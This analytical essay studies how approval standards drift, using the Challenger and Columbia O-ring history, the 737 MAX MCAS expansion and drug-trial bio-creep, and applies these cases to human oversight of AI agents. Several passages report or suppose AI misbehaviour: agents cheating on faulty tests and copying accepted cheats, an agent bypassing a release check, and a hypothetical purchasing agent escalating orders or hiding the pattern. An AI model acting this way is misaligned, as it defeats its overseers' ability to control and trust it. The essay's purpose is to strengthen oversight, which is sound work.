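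| Review of evidence | Thiokol calculates that erosion cannot exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring missing 0.095 inches still seals in a test | Thiokol says cold made the leak likelier, and finds the damage consistent with earlier flights | Engineers conclude that the leak test was too weak to reveal a bad seal |
| Acceptance | Headquarters accepts that some erosion may occur | Headquarters accepts the risk on a chart that cites the review after 41-B | The manager presents the problem to headquarters as closed and waives the constraint |
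| First launch afterwards | April 1984 | April 1985 | July 1985 |

The first round replaced "no damage" with a number. In the laboratory, a ring had survived about 5 percent more erosion than the worst that Thiokol thought possible. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, later told the Presidential Commission that the margin was a factor of two and a half. He was comparing the results of a later test with the worst erosion seen in a booster joint instead of the worst that the analysis allowed.

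The second round accepted a different kind of damage. The figure of 0.090 inches applied to a ring that had already sealed, but soot behind a ring meant that gas had got past it before it sealed. The third round also accepted damage to the backup ring, and it made later damage look mild to reviewers, who could now compare it with erosion of 0.171 inches. An appendix to the Presidential Commission's report traces how reviews described the damage from flight to flight. After erosion of 0.064 inches at a nozzle joint in August 1985, the reviews recorded damage "within experience base". After 0.075 inches in October, the phrase was "within previously accepted experience". After 0.039 inches in November, participants in the headquarters review were told that there had been no anomalies.

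"Within experience base" has the same defect as "nothing unusual" in the purchasing agent's instructions, because each accepted case enlarges the base. Commissioner Hotz suggested to Mulloy that as experience of erosion went up, so had the criteria for flight, and Mulloy agreed.

Meanwhile the written standard had become stricter. In December 1982 Marshall reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, because tests had shown that the secondary ring could lose contact as pressure rose. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters waived the rule in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Two years later, managers still cited the backup ring as a reason to accept damage to the primary one.

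NASA's tolerance of erosion grew much more consistently than the erosion itself. In the joints between booster segments, where *Challenger*'s seal failed, the deepest erosion on any earlier flight was 0.053 inches, on the second shuttle flight in 1981. It did not come up in the reviews before the third flight. No later reading in those joints exceeded 0.040 inches.

### Why the damage looked harmless

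In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why competent engineers were not more alarmed. Signals were *mixed* when a clean flight followed a damaged one, as happened twice in a row in late 1984, and people thought they had understood or fixed the problem. Signals were *weak* when the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur, as with Flight 51-C, which followed what Thiokol called the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Signals became *routine* when damage occurred so often that it seemed normal.

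A safe return was weak evidence that the seals were adequate. If every launch had carried a 4 percent chance of disaster, NASA would still have had a 38 percent chance of completing the 24 safe flights that preceded *Challenger*. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Presidential Commission, compared relying on past safe flights to playing Russian roulette.

The record contained a better warning. On the night before *Challenger*'s last launch, with freezing weather forecast, managers looked at the temperatures of only the flights that had suffered ring damage. Those ranged from 53 to 75 degrees Fahrenheit, with no obvious pattern. With the undamaged flights included, all four flights at 63 degrees or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66 degrees or above. The joint was at 31 degrees at launch. A finance manager who studies only the prepayments that went wrong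 could miss a pattern in the same way.

Vaughan also blames what she calls a *culture of production*. NASA needed launches to meet its scientific schedule and to secure money from Congress each year. It stopped flying to fix obvious threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but the schedule left no room for a long study of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. People accepted this more easily because they had followed every rule and so believed they had done everything they could for safety.

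### How four levels of review approved the same mistake

Before each launch, the evidence went through a Flight Readiness Review. Thiokol presented it to Marshall, Marshall to the Johnson Space Center, and Johnson to headquarters. Vaughan describes the process as formal, adversarial and open to all. She argues that it still approved the drift, because top administrators and other specialists depended on the project engineers for their information. Each level could challenge the reasoning but had little independent evidence for checking the facts.

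She calls this *structural secrecy*, meaning that the way an organization is divided up, and who depends on whom for information, can hide how serious a problem is from the people meant to oversee it, even if nobody conceals anything. In February 1985, for instance, an 18-page analysis that Mulloy took to a review at Marshall named cold as a factor in the damage on flight 51-C. Shortening a briefing for busy superiors is normal, but the one-page chart that reached headquarters nine days later did not mention temperature, which mattered most.

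Adding levels of review does not help much in that situation. If four reviewers each miss a flaw 40 percent of the time, and do so independently, all four will miss it less than 3 percent of the time. But if they all work from a summary that omits the flaw, they can all miss it no matter how hard they question the presenter. Similarly, a company whose manager, department head and auditor all read the same justification from its purchasing agent may in effect have only one review.

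NASA's internal safety organization relied on the agency for its money and authority, and could not run its own tests. An outside safety panel was independent but visited infrequently, and engineers told it only about problems they already considered serious.

The launch constraint was a formal stop, but Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row, and the levels above Marshall apparently did not know it existed. In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-open problems. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, recommended closing the one behind the constraint while he was still working on a solution. When the commission's chairman asked him why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking staff marked the problem closed five days before *Challenger* flew, which Mulloy said was an error, so the constraint did not come up in the final review.

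### Columbia

On February 1, 2003, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way home, killing all seven people on board, as many as had died on *Challenger*. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had hit its wing during launch. Foam strikes, like O-ring erosion, had happened on many earlier flights. A few days after the accident, the shuttle programme's manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a similar piece of foam and said "We were comfortable with it," doubting that foam had caused the accident.

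The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that several practices from the *Challenger* period had returned, among them inadequate concern about departures from expected performance, a silent safety programme and schedule pressure. Yet according to Vaughan, NASA had responded to the first accident by moving or retiring the managers responsible, recording anomalies so they could be tracked over time, and letting engineers attend every level of the readiness review.

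Its reform of safety oversight was weaker. The commission had asked for a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but each space centre kept its own safety organization, which reported to the centre's director. Vaughan adds that these local offices got their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority, which would own the shuttle's technical requirements and decide every waiver to them, with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under that arrangement Mulloy could not have waived his own constraint. (Whether something similar would work for limits on an AI agent depends on details that come later.)

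### Mistake or misconduct?

The commission and Vaughan disagree about the managers' conduct. The commission thought that managers at Marshall and Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous, in the words of *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, and had failed to tell senior officials or act promptly. Vaughan concluded that the accident came from "mistake, not misconduct". She rejects the idea that managers calculated the risk to the crew and took it to stay on schedule.

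Some of the evidence fits her account well. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a briefing that listed every earlier case of O-ring damage and recommended that the shuttle keep flying, so they were not covering up the problem. But the briefing also limits how much structural secrecy can explain, because the commission judged it detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight, and headquarters did not demand one.

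Other evidence is harder to reconcile with her account. She writes that everyone at the agency knew about the problem and its history. But NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told the commission that he would have insisted on a redesign had he known in 1982 that the joint lacked a backup, and the chief of the astronaut office wrote of a "secret seal" that nobody he knew had heard about. Some people close to the problem had also not come to see it as normal. In July 1985 Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly called flying without fear of failure a "mistakenly accepted position" and warned of a catastrophe. His colleague Robert Ebeling thought Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seal, but said he had unfortunately not told "the right people."

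Some engineers still judged the damage by the old standard, so the organization had not normalized it in the sense that every member's judgement had shifted. Those engineers lost the argument, which suggests that power mattered as well as perception. Vaughan allows for this when she criticizes the commission for overlooking how managers' authority stifled engineers.

*Columbia* strengthens Vaughan's case because a similar pattern appeared under different managers, but it is not an independent test of her theory, since she worked as a researcher and writer on the staff of the board that investigated it. Researchers also studied *Challenger* and *Columbia* because both ended in disaster. Vaughan describes shuttles as having anomalies on many parts on every mission, and NASA must have accepted a good many that never hurt anyone, so we cannot estimate from these two accidents how often normalization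 ends badly.

### MCAS and the missing baseline

In the 737 MAX case, unlike the O-ring case at NASA, engineers gave an automated system more authority. Boeing made this change to the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) late in the new airliner's approval. MCAS is software that pushes the plane's nose down when a sensor indicates that it is too high, by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Faulty sensor readings repeatedly set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

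As first designed, MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speeds and in conditions that airline flights do not normally meet. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, test pilots found that the plane handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016, a year before the aircraft was approved, Boeing responded by letting MCAS work at those speeds too and by more than quadrupling its maximum movement, to 2.5 degrees.

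Two senior Boeing managers approved the redesign on the morning of March 30 to fix the stall problem. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not determine whether the chief technical pilot did.

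Accounts of who else reviewed the change differ mainly in emphasis. The government's inspector general found that Boeing had submitted no documents to the FAA detailing it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people who decided how much training pilots would need said they did not. Boeing replied that it had told regulators on numerous occasions and that FAA staff had watched the expanded system in flight tests. Both accounts can be true, because Boeing could have told some people at the FAA without the decision-makers hearing about it. Some of the final test flights, however, used the older, weaker version of the system, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report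 finds*.

The people who did not know about the expansion of MCAS were judging the aircraft against an outdated baseline. Boeing had given MCAS a less critical safety rating because it assumed the system would rarely activate, and Insurance Journal (2020) reports that this rating spared the system more complex assessments. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from several countries' aviation regulators, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing had not updated the certification plans and some of the safety documents to describe the expansion.

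Boeing had also chosen a convenient comparison from the beginning. In 2013 a group of employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to "speed trim", an older system on the 737. Their notes explain that calling it a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". A less flattering comparison was available. Boeing had already put a version of MCAS on an Air Force tanker, where it drew on two sensors instead of one, had less power, and gave way when the pilot pulled back on the stick. (What a proposal should be compared with is a large enough question to need rules of its own.)

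The tanker's version could also move the stabilizer only once each time it activated. On the 737 MAX, the 2.5-degree limit applied to each movement, and the system could then move the stabilizer again, as it did more than 20 times during the Lion Air flight. A purchasing agent that splits a $24,000 purchase into three orders exploits the same weakness in a limit on single actions, though MCAS had no goal of evading its limit.

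Structural secrecy was at least as strong in the 737 MAX programme as at NASA. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers. Boeing paid and supervised the about 1,500 employees who had authority to check its work on the FAA's behalf. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It initially retained approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but handed both over to Boeing in the last few months.

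Republicans on the committee did not endorse its report. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* quotes their senior member, Sam Graves, as saying the investigation began by concluding that the system was broken and "worked backwards from there". But the central finding has support beyond the committee's Democrats. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) concluded in a later audit that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, and that it had still led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS.

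The 737 MAX is only a loose fit for normalized deviance, though people often cite it as an example. Boeing more than quadrupled the movement MCAS could command in one step, without a long series of tolerated warnings beforehand. The case is more like a standing permission whose scope changes after someone has granted it. A rule that any increase in a system's authority reopens its earlier approvals would probably have caught the MCAS change. It would have done little for NASA, which reopened the question of O-ring damage several times and kept reaching the same answer.

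### When the proposer chooses the next case

An AI proposer, such as a purchasing agent, differs from both examples because it can look at what the manager approved last week and ask for more. The erosion on the next shuttle flight did not depend on how much erosion headquarters had just accepted, apart from one indirect link. To make sure the rings sealed, NASA and Thiokol raised the leak-test pressure, which blew holes in the protective putty and let jets of hot gas reach the rings. Damage to the booster joints then rose from one of the first nine flights to more than half of later ones.

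The difference in speed is easy to calculate. Suppose the worst case accepted so far always becomes the new standard. If each case is an independent draw from the same range of possibilities, the nth has a 1 in n chance of being the worst yet, and the expected number of new highs in 24 cases is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/24 ≈ 3.8

The next 76 cases would add only about 1.4 more new highs. An agent that always asks for slightly more than last time sets 24 new highs in 24 requests and does not slow down. NASA's record therefore shows that a limit can erode far enough to kill people even when the argument's third premise is false and the proposer is not aiming for the new edge. When the proposer is aiming for it, the edge can move much faster.

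An agent may also learn which justifications get its proposals approved. People at NASA did something like this when they reused "within experience base" from one review to the next, but they had colleagues who wrote angry memos, and commissioners could later read Ray's objections from the 1970s and Boisjoly's from 1985. If a single agent chooses the order of the proposals, collects the evidence and writes the justification, there may be no dissenting memo. Adding copies of the same model would not obviously produce one.

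In other respects the company is better off than NASA was. It knows the size of an order before approving it, whereas NASA learned how badly a ring had eroded only after recovering the booster and taking it apart. Inspectors found the 0.171-inch erosion eight weeks after the flight, and another shuttle had gone up in the meantime. The company can also test whether the agent is fitting its requests to what the manager will approve. It can run the agent in a simulated purchasing department with a stricter manager and see whether its requests shrink. NASA had no equivalent test, because O-rings do not respond to how strict their reviewers are.

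A deliberate climb in order size is conspicuous. If ten orders came in random order of size, the chance of each being larger than all the earlier ones would be 1 in 10!, or about 1 in 3.6 million. A growing company's orders tend to rise, so such a run does not establish the agent's motive. A simple program can still find this pattern, which never appeared in the erosion of NASA's booster joints.

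An agent that learned to avoid attention could break up the run by placing two small orders after each increase. The manager would then see every worrying order followed by harmless ones, the kind of mixed signals that reassured NASA's engineers. The manager could still detect the pattern by counting new highs, meaning orders larger than all earlier ones. Thirty orders in random sequence should contain about four new highs, while this agent's thirty would contain ten.

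## Evidence on people who approve the work of AI agents

Someone supervising an AI agent may have to answer dozens of approval requests in an afternoon, whereas NASA's managers had weeks between launches to think about a damaged seal. Most of the data on how people answer these requests come from programming tools, especially Claude Code, and from the companies that sell them.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of permission prompts to run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 percent. Anthropic does not describe the sample behind either number, so the difference is not evidence of a rise.

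Neither figure shows that people are careless, since most of the requests may have been harmless. One way to test for carelessness is to plant a command that any careful person would refuse. Anthropic commissioned a test of this kind with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. Anthropic's "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

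An approval from these testers is almost no evidence that a command is legitimate, since it multiplies the odds by at most 1.16, compared with 2.5 for Yan's participants. Real users may judge commands more accurately, because the testers had no stake in the practice project. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was explaining why it would make auto mode the default on several of its plans.

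People refuse far more often when the agent asks about something larger. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39 percent of these plans. By the formula for the information in a verdict, a decision on a plan carries about 0.96 bits, compared with 0.19 for a decision on a single command. Users reject some plans only because they prefer another approach, so not every rejection marks a limit. Even so, the company with the purchasing agent would probably learn more by asking the manager about next month's buying plan than about her two-hundredth order.

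### Fatigue, trust or monitoring

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that this share rises to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for new users. A turn is the work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

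Fatigue could explain the rise in automatic approval. Anthropic uses the term *approval fatigue* for when people answer so many prompts that they stop paying close attention. In the planted-command experiment, testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. People who click quickly may be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Amazon security executive Eric Brandwine says people who repeatedly judge an agent's actions start out doing a good job, then an okay job, and soon a poor one, but he gives no figures.

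Brandwine links this to normalization of deviance, and his example is a nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day but not after weeks of false ones. However, the nurse has stopped checking, whereas the engineers Vaughan studied kept examining the damage and changed what they accepted. An agent would need different tactics to exploit each failure. A manager who has stopped reading requests will approve $90,000 as readily as $35,000, so the agent gains nothing by raising the amount gradually, and she may be attentive again the next morning. If her limit has shifted instead, she will still refuse $90,000 but will approve $45,000 even when she is alert. Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command with no gradual escalation before it, which looks like inattention.

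The agent may also have become reliable enough to justify the extra latitude. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Someone who checked less in December was therefore not necessarily taking more risk than in August. However, the company relied on Claude to judge which tasks had succeeded.

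Anthropic favors the explanation that experienced users supervise differently. New users who approve every step have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. Across about 400,000 sessions, people made roughly 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it.

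But interruptions are a poor measure of vigilance. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more input. And monitoring works best where people can easily undo mistakes, as they often can in programming, whereas a finance manager who interrupts an agent after it has paid a supplier is too late to stop the payment.

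Individual users may have changed less than these averages suggest. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start.

The average can also rise smoothly when individual users change abruptly, if each switches on full auto-approval at a different point. Many users do seem to grant latitude in large steps. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were as broad as "any command that begins with python", the same permission that Trębacz and colleagues found inside OpenAI. A user who writes such a rule skips the thirty small approvals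 in the argument for erosion.

### When reviewers disagree

Two attentive reviewers can disagree about which actions to allow. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), a language model played three reviewers in turn, one cautious, one pragmatic and one focused on strict compliance. Each reviewer classified the same 125 actions by a programming agent as safe, needing approval or to be blocked. Their agreement, measured by the *kappa* statistic, was 0.52.

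Kappa measures how far reviewers agree beyond what chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two managers each approve half of all orders. If they tossed coins to decide, they would agree on 50 percent of orders. If they actually agree on 76 percent, kappa is (0.76 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.52. Turan used Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea to three or more reviewers. In pairs, the cautious and strict reviewers agreed fairly well (0.71), but the pragmatic reviewer agreed less with the strict one (0.47) and the cautious one (0.42). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe.

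Reviewers can produce a kappa this low even when each is certain of every decision. Suppose orders are spread evenly from $10,000 to $60,000, one manager approves everything up to $30,000, and her colleague approves everything up to $43,000. They agree on 74 percent of orders, and kappa is 0.51. If they share the work equally and the company pools their verdicts, it will see half the orders between $30,000 and $43,000 approved, although each manager applies a fixed limit. If the more lenient manager then takes on more of the reviewing, approvals in that range will rise, which looks like drift even though neither manager's limit has changed. An agent might also learn to send its larger orders when the more lenient manager is on duty.

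The company therefore has to track each reviewer separately to find out whether the limit of what that reviewer will approve has moved. It also has to know how consistent each reviewer is, because kappa does not distinguish two reviewers with different limits from two who are erratic. Showing each reviewer some orders twice would help measure consistency.

The figure of 0.52 is a poor guide to how much human reviewers would disagree. Turan chose personas that differed in caution and deliberately filled the set with hard cases, so people reviewing ordinary orders might agree much more.

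Turan also simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20 percent. If the reviewer starts to tire after 25 reviews, sending them 64 percent of the actions lets 42 percent of the dangerous ones through, because the automated filter misses some and the reviewer misses others. Sending them every action lets 57 percent of the dangerous ones through. Turan says this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. Nobody has yet fitted such a curve to people reviewing agents over a long period. Results from Anthropic's testers provide two rough points on one, and those testers were far from perfect even when fresh.

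### When approvals become training data

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that careless approvals could change the agent as well as the reviewer. Companies commonly train language models on human feedback, and they often judge agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove. A tired reviewer may approve a proposal because its explanation reads smoothly. If the company counts that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make careful review harder, so later approvals are even less reliable. Mitchell and her co-authors describe this as a possible loop in a position paper and did not measure it.

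Suppose the purchasing agent mentions the main risk in half of its justifications and omits it from the rest. The manager approves 80 percent of orders when the risk is mentioned and 95 percent when it is omitted. The company then trains each new version of the agent to imitate the mix of justifications in the approved orders. Each round multiplies the ratio of justifications that omit the risk to those that mention it by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. After ten rounds, 85 percent of justifications omit the risk, and the approval rate has risen from 87.5 to about 93 percent.

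In this example, the orders are no larger or riskier than before, and the manager responds to each kind of justification as she always did, but the company would still see her approving more. The loop can therefore operate without any change in the limit on what she will approve, although an agent that has learned to leave out risks could use the same skill to get larger orders through. The loop does depend on the company treating raw approvals as a measure of quality. If the company trained instead on how orders turned out, omitting the risk would be rewarded only if it led to better orders.

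### What agents do after a verdict

The argument for erosion also assumes that the proposer aims its next request at whatever will now pass. Brandwine's account of refusals at Amazon suggests that agents behave a little differently. An agent told to upgrade a database may fix on deleting and recreating it. If told it lacks permission, the agent looks for another route to the same goal. Brandwine says the results are much better when people explain that the deletion would disrupt a live service and tell the agent to avoid that. In a similar case from Anthropic's log of its own incidents, a check blocked an agent from releasing software, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check.

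Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reports the same benefit from giving reasons. Its automated reviewer blocks about 4 percent of the actions it examines and sends the agent an explanation. The agent can often then narrow the action or avoid the risky step. Both companies are describing their own practice, and neither reports a controlled comparison of refusals with and without reasons.

A refused agent may make a different kind of request instead of a smaller one. If the manager refuses a $37,000 prepayment without giving a reason, the agent might propose a lease with a large deposit. If she explains that the company knows nothing about the supplier, a cooperative agent can look for a reference or suggest a small trial order. But an agent that only wants the order approved can use the same explanation to write a more persuasive request.

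The best data on proposers concern what they do after an approval. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then let agents read a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

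Most of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model. The other OpenAI models and two small open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The effect is large but did not appear in every model, so a company would need to test the model it uses.

A single acceptance did most of the damage. In one experiment, the main model cheated 44 percent of the time with no accepted cheat in the record, 96 percent with one and 100 percent with three. For an older model, GPT-4.1, the figures were 9, 86 and 94 percent. Later approvals added little, at least when there was only one trick to copy. (The cheats didn't get bolder from round to round, so the experiments say nothing about a series of growing requests.)

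The reviewer in these experiments was an automatic check that accepted any code that passed the visible tests. Its standard stayed the same throughout, and only the proposers changed. This supports the premise that proposers move toward what passes, even when a written rule forbids it. It also suggests that an approval can influence agents other than the one that received it. If a company's twenty purchasing agents share a log, one split order that goes through could teach all of them to split orders.

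Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. When an AI reviewer checked the code, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record used it themselves. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed an acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. Vaid suggests that the record gave agents a working method as well as a sign of permission. Reviewers need old refusals to be easy to find as precedents, but an agent that reads the same file may learn a technique from them.

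The agents' learning faded when the conversation ended. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Restarting an agent may therefore undo much of what it learned from an approval, if the company doesn't give it the old log.

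AI reviewers can misread an earlier approval too. Anthropic tested the reviewer in auto mode on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized, and the reviewer let 17 percent through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, for instance because the user had approved a similar action earlier. This is the closest these data come to showing erosion by precedent, but there were only about nine misses, and Anthropic does not say how many resulted from an earlier approval.

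### The missing experiment

None of these studies tracks how the edge of what one reviewer will approve changes over a long run of AI proposals. Anthropic's testers each judged one planted command, its usage data include no rating of what people approved, and Vaid's experiments had no human reviewers. The premise that each approval moves the edge outward by a similar proportion is therefore still untested in the case that matters most for AI agents, one person reviewing many of their proposals.

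An experiment could test it fairly directly. Researchers would recruit people with purchasing experience, randomly assign them to four groups, and have them review an agent's orders over several weeks.

| Group | What the managers review | What the comparison with the climbing group would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing | After each approval, the agent asks for 8 percent more | |
| Level | The same number of orders, with no upward trend | Whether time and fatigue alone loosen the edge |
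| Watching | The climbing group's orders, which someone else approves or refuses | Whether seeing larger orders is enough, without approving them |
| Jumping | Level orders, then a sudden rise to the climbing group's final amounts | Whether small steps matter |

The researchers would measure each manager's edge at the start, after one, ten and thirty approvals, and again after a week off. Each measurement could use twenty orders near the suspected edge. If the manager's band is about $8,000 wide, as in the earlier example, this would estimate its midpoint with a standard error of about $800 at best. An 8 percent step from $30,000 is $2,400, and the researchers could detect much smaller movements by averaging over fifty managers per group.

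The measurement orders are close to the edge and could move it. To check for this, the researchers could test some managers only at the end and see whether their edges differ from those of managers who went through every measurement. They should also make the orders turn out equally well in every group and give all the managers the same amount of information about the results. Otherwise, a higher edge in the climbing group might reflect a better record.

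If the argument for erosion is right, the climbing group should finish with the highest edge and keep most of the increase after the week off. Its edge should also rise by about the same proportion between the twentieth and thirtieth approvals as over the first ten, and testing this requires one more measurement at twenty. If the edge rises at first and then levels off, small approvals have a limited effect. If the level group's edge rises just as much and falls back after the week off, the main problem is fatigue, and a company should worry more about how many requests its managers get than about their order.

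Companies could get a rougher answer with less effort from records they already hold. Anthropic, for example, can link a Claude Code user's sessions over time. It could have raters grade the risk of each command without knowing its date, then check whether users later approve commands as risky as those they once refused. A rise in the risk users accept would not prove that earlier approvals caused it, because the agent will also have improved and learned what each user tends to accept. But if most users' limits stayed the same over hundreds of sessions, the argument for erosion would be much weaker, at least for programmers.

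## What each new proposal is compared with

Suppose the manager has just approved a prepayment of $10,800 and the agent asks for $11,664. The request is 8 percent above the last one and about 17 percent above her original limit of $10,000. If she tolerates increases of up to 10 percent, she should approve it on the first comparison and refuse it on the second. If the requests keep rising by 8 percent and she always compares them with the last order, the prepayment reaches about $100,600 after thirty approvals, whereas she approves only one increase if she always compares them with the $10,000.

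A proposal's *reference point* is the earlier state or standard with which a reviewer compares it. NASA's reviewers moved their reference point each time they accepted damage as "within experience base". Medical regulators have a name for this problem, and statisticians have simulated the effects of different reference points over a long run of approvals.

### Bio-creep in drug trials

A new drug that works slightly less well than the old one can still be worth having, for instance because it is cheaper or has fewer side effects. A *non-inferiority trial* tests whether the new treatment is worse than the standard one by no more than a set amount, the *non-inferiority margin*. If the standard drug cures 80 percent of patients and the margin is 5 percentage points, the trial has to show with high confidence that the new drug cures more than 75 percent.

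According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, US and European regulators use two bounds and apply the narrower. One preserves part of the standard drug's effect, typically at least half. The other is the clinically acceptable loss, given the new drug's other advantages.

The required half is half of whatever the comparison drug achieves. If three drugs in succession each kept only half the effect of the one before, the third would have an eighth of the original effect, and all three would have met the first bound. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe this cycle, usually called *bio-creep*, in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparison for the next trial. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the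 trials that first compared the reference drug with a placebo.

The steps can be large. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, found that comparisons of coronary stents and heart valves often had relative margins above 1.5, which allows the new device to cause 50% more bad outcomes than the old one. Often the new device had no clear advantage to make up for this. Two steps of that size would allow 2.25 times as many bad outcomes as the original device.

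Sloppy trials make bio-creep more likely. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10 percent of participants switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5 percent to between 8 and 10 percent, because switching makes the two groups more alike. A manager who approves any order she can't tell apart from the last one has a similar weakness, since orders look more alike when she reads them less carefully.

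It is harder to say how often bio-creep happens. The study of margins looked at registered and published trials and concluded that margins do not protect against degradation on average. But a series of slightly worse drugs amounts to bio-creep only if each drug becomes the comparison for the next.

### Approving updates to medical software

A company can propose a new version of its software every month, so long chains of proposals form easily. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval, but in 2019 it suggested agreeing in advance on a procedure for changes. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) asked what such a procedure should compare each new version with.

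They simulated a program that decides whether a patient has some condition. Its *sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition whom it identifies, and its *specificity* is the share of patients without it whom it correctly clears. A change was acceptable if it made neither measure more than 5 percentage points worse and improved at least one. Feng and colleagues compared several rules, including these:

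- The "Reset" rule compares each proposal with the last approved version.
- The "Baseline" rule compares it with the original version.
- The budgeted rule compares it with every version approved so far, and also limits the expected number of mistaken approvals.

The budget works by addition. If a test has a chance αᵢ of passing an unacceptable change, the expected number of bad approvals over a series of tests is at most

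α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ

The budgeted rule keeps this sum at or below 0.2 within a moving window of fifteen rounds. If it spread the budget evenly, each test could have an error rate of about 1.3 percent. The other two rules allow 5 percent per test, which adds up to 0.75 over fifteen tests. As old tests leave the window, their share of the budget becomes available again. With an unlimited window, the budget would eventually run so low that hardly anything could pass.

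In the first simulation, the developer's proposals got slowly worse. Each proposal was 2.5 points worse than the current version on either sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. Each such change is acceptable under the definition, but two in a row leave both measures 1.25 points lower. Both measures started near 79 percent. After 200 rounds, the Reset rule had approved about nine changes, and both were near 72 percent. Out of every thousand patients with the condition, the final version would miss about 73 more than the original. A direct comparison with the original would have ruled out the final version because of the total loss of about seven points.

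The budgeted rule and the Baseline rule, which has no budget, each approved about one change and ended near 78 percent. The reference point therefore accounted for nearly all of the effect in this simulation.

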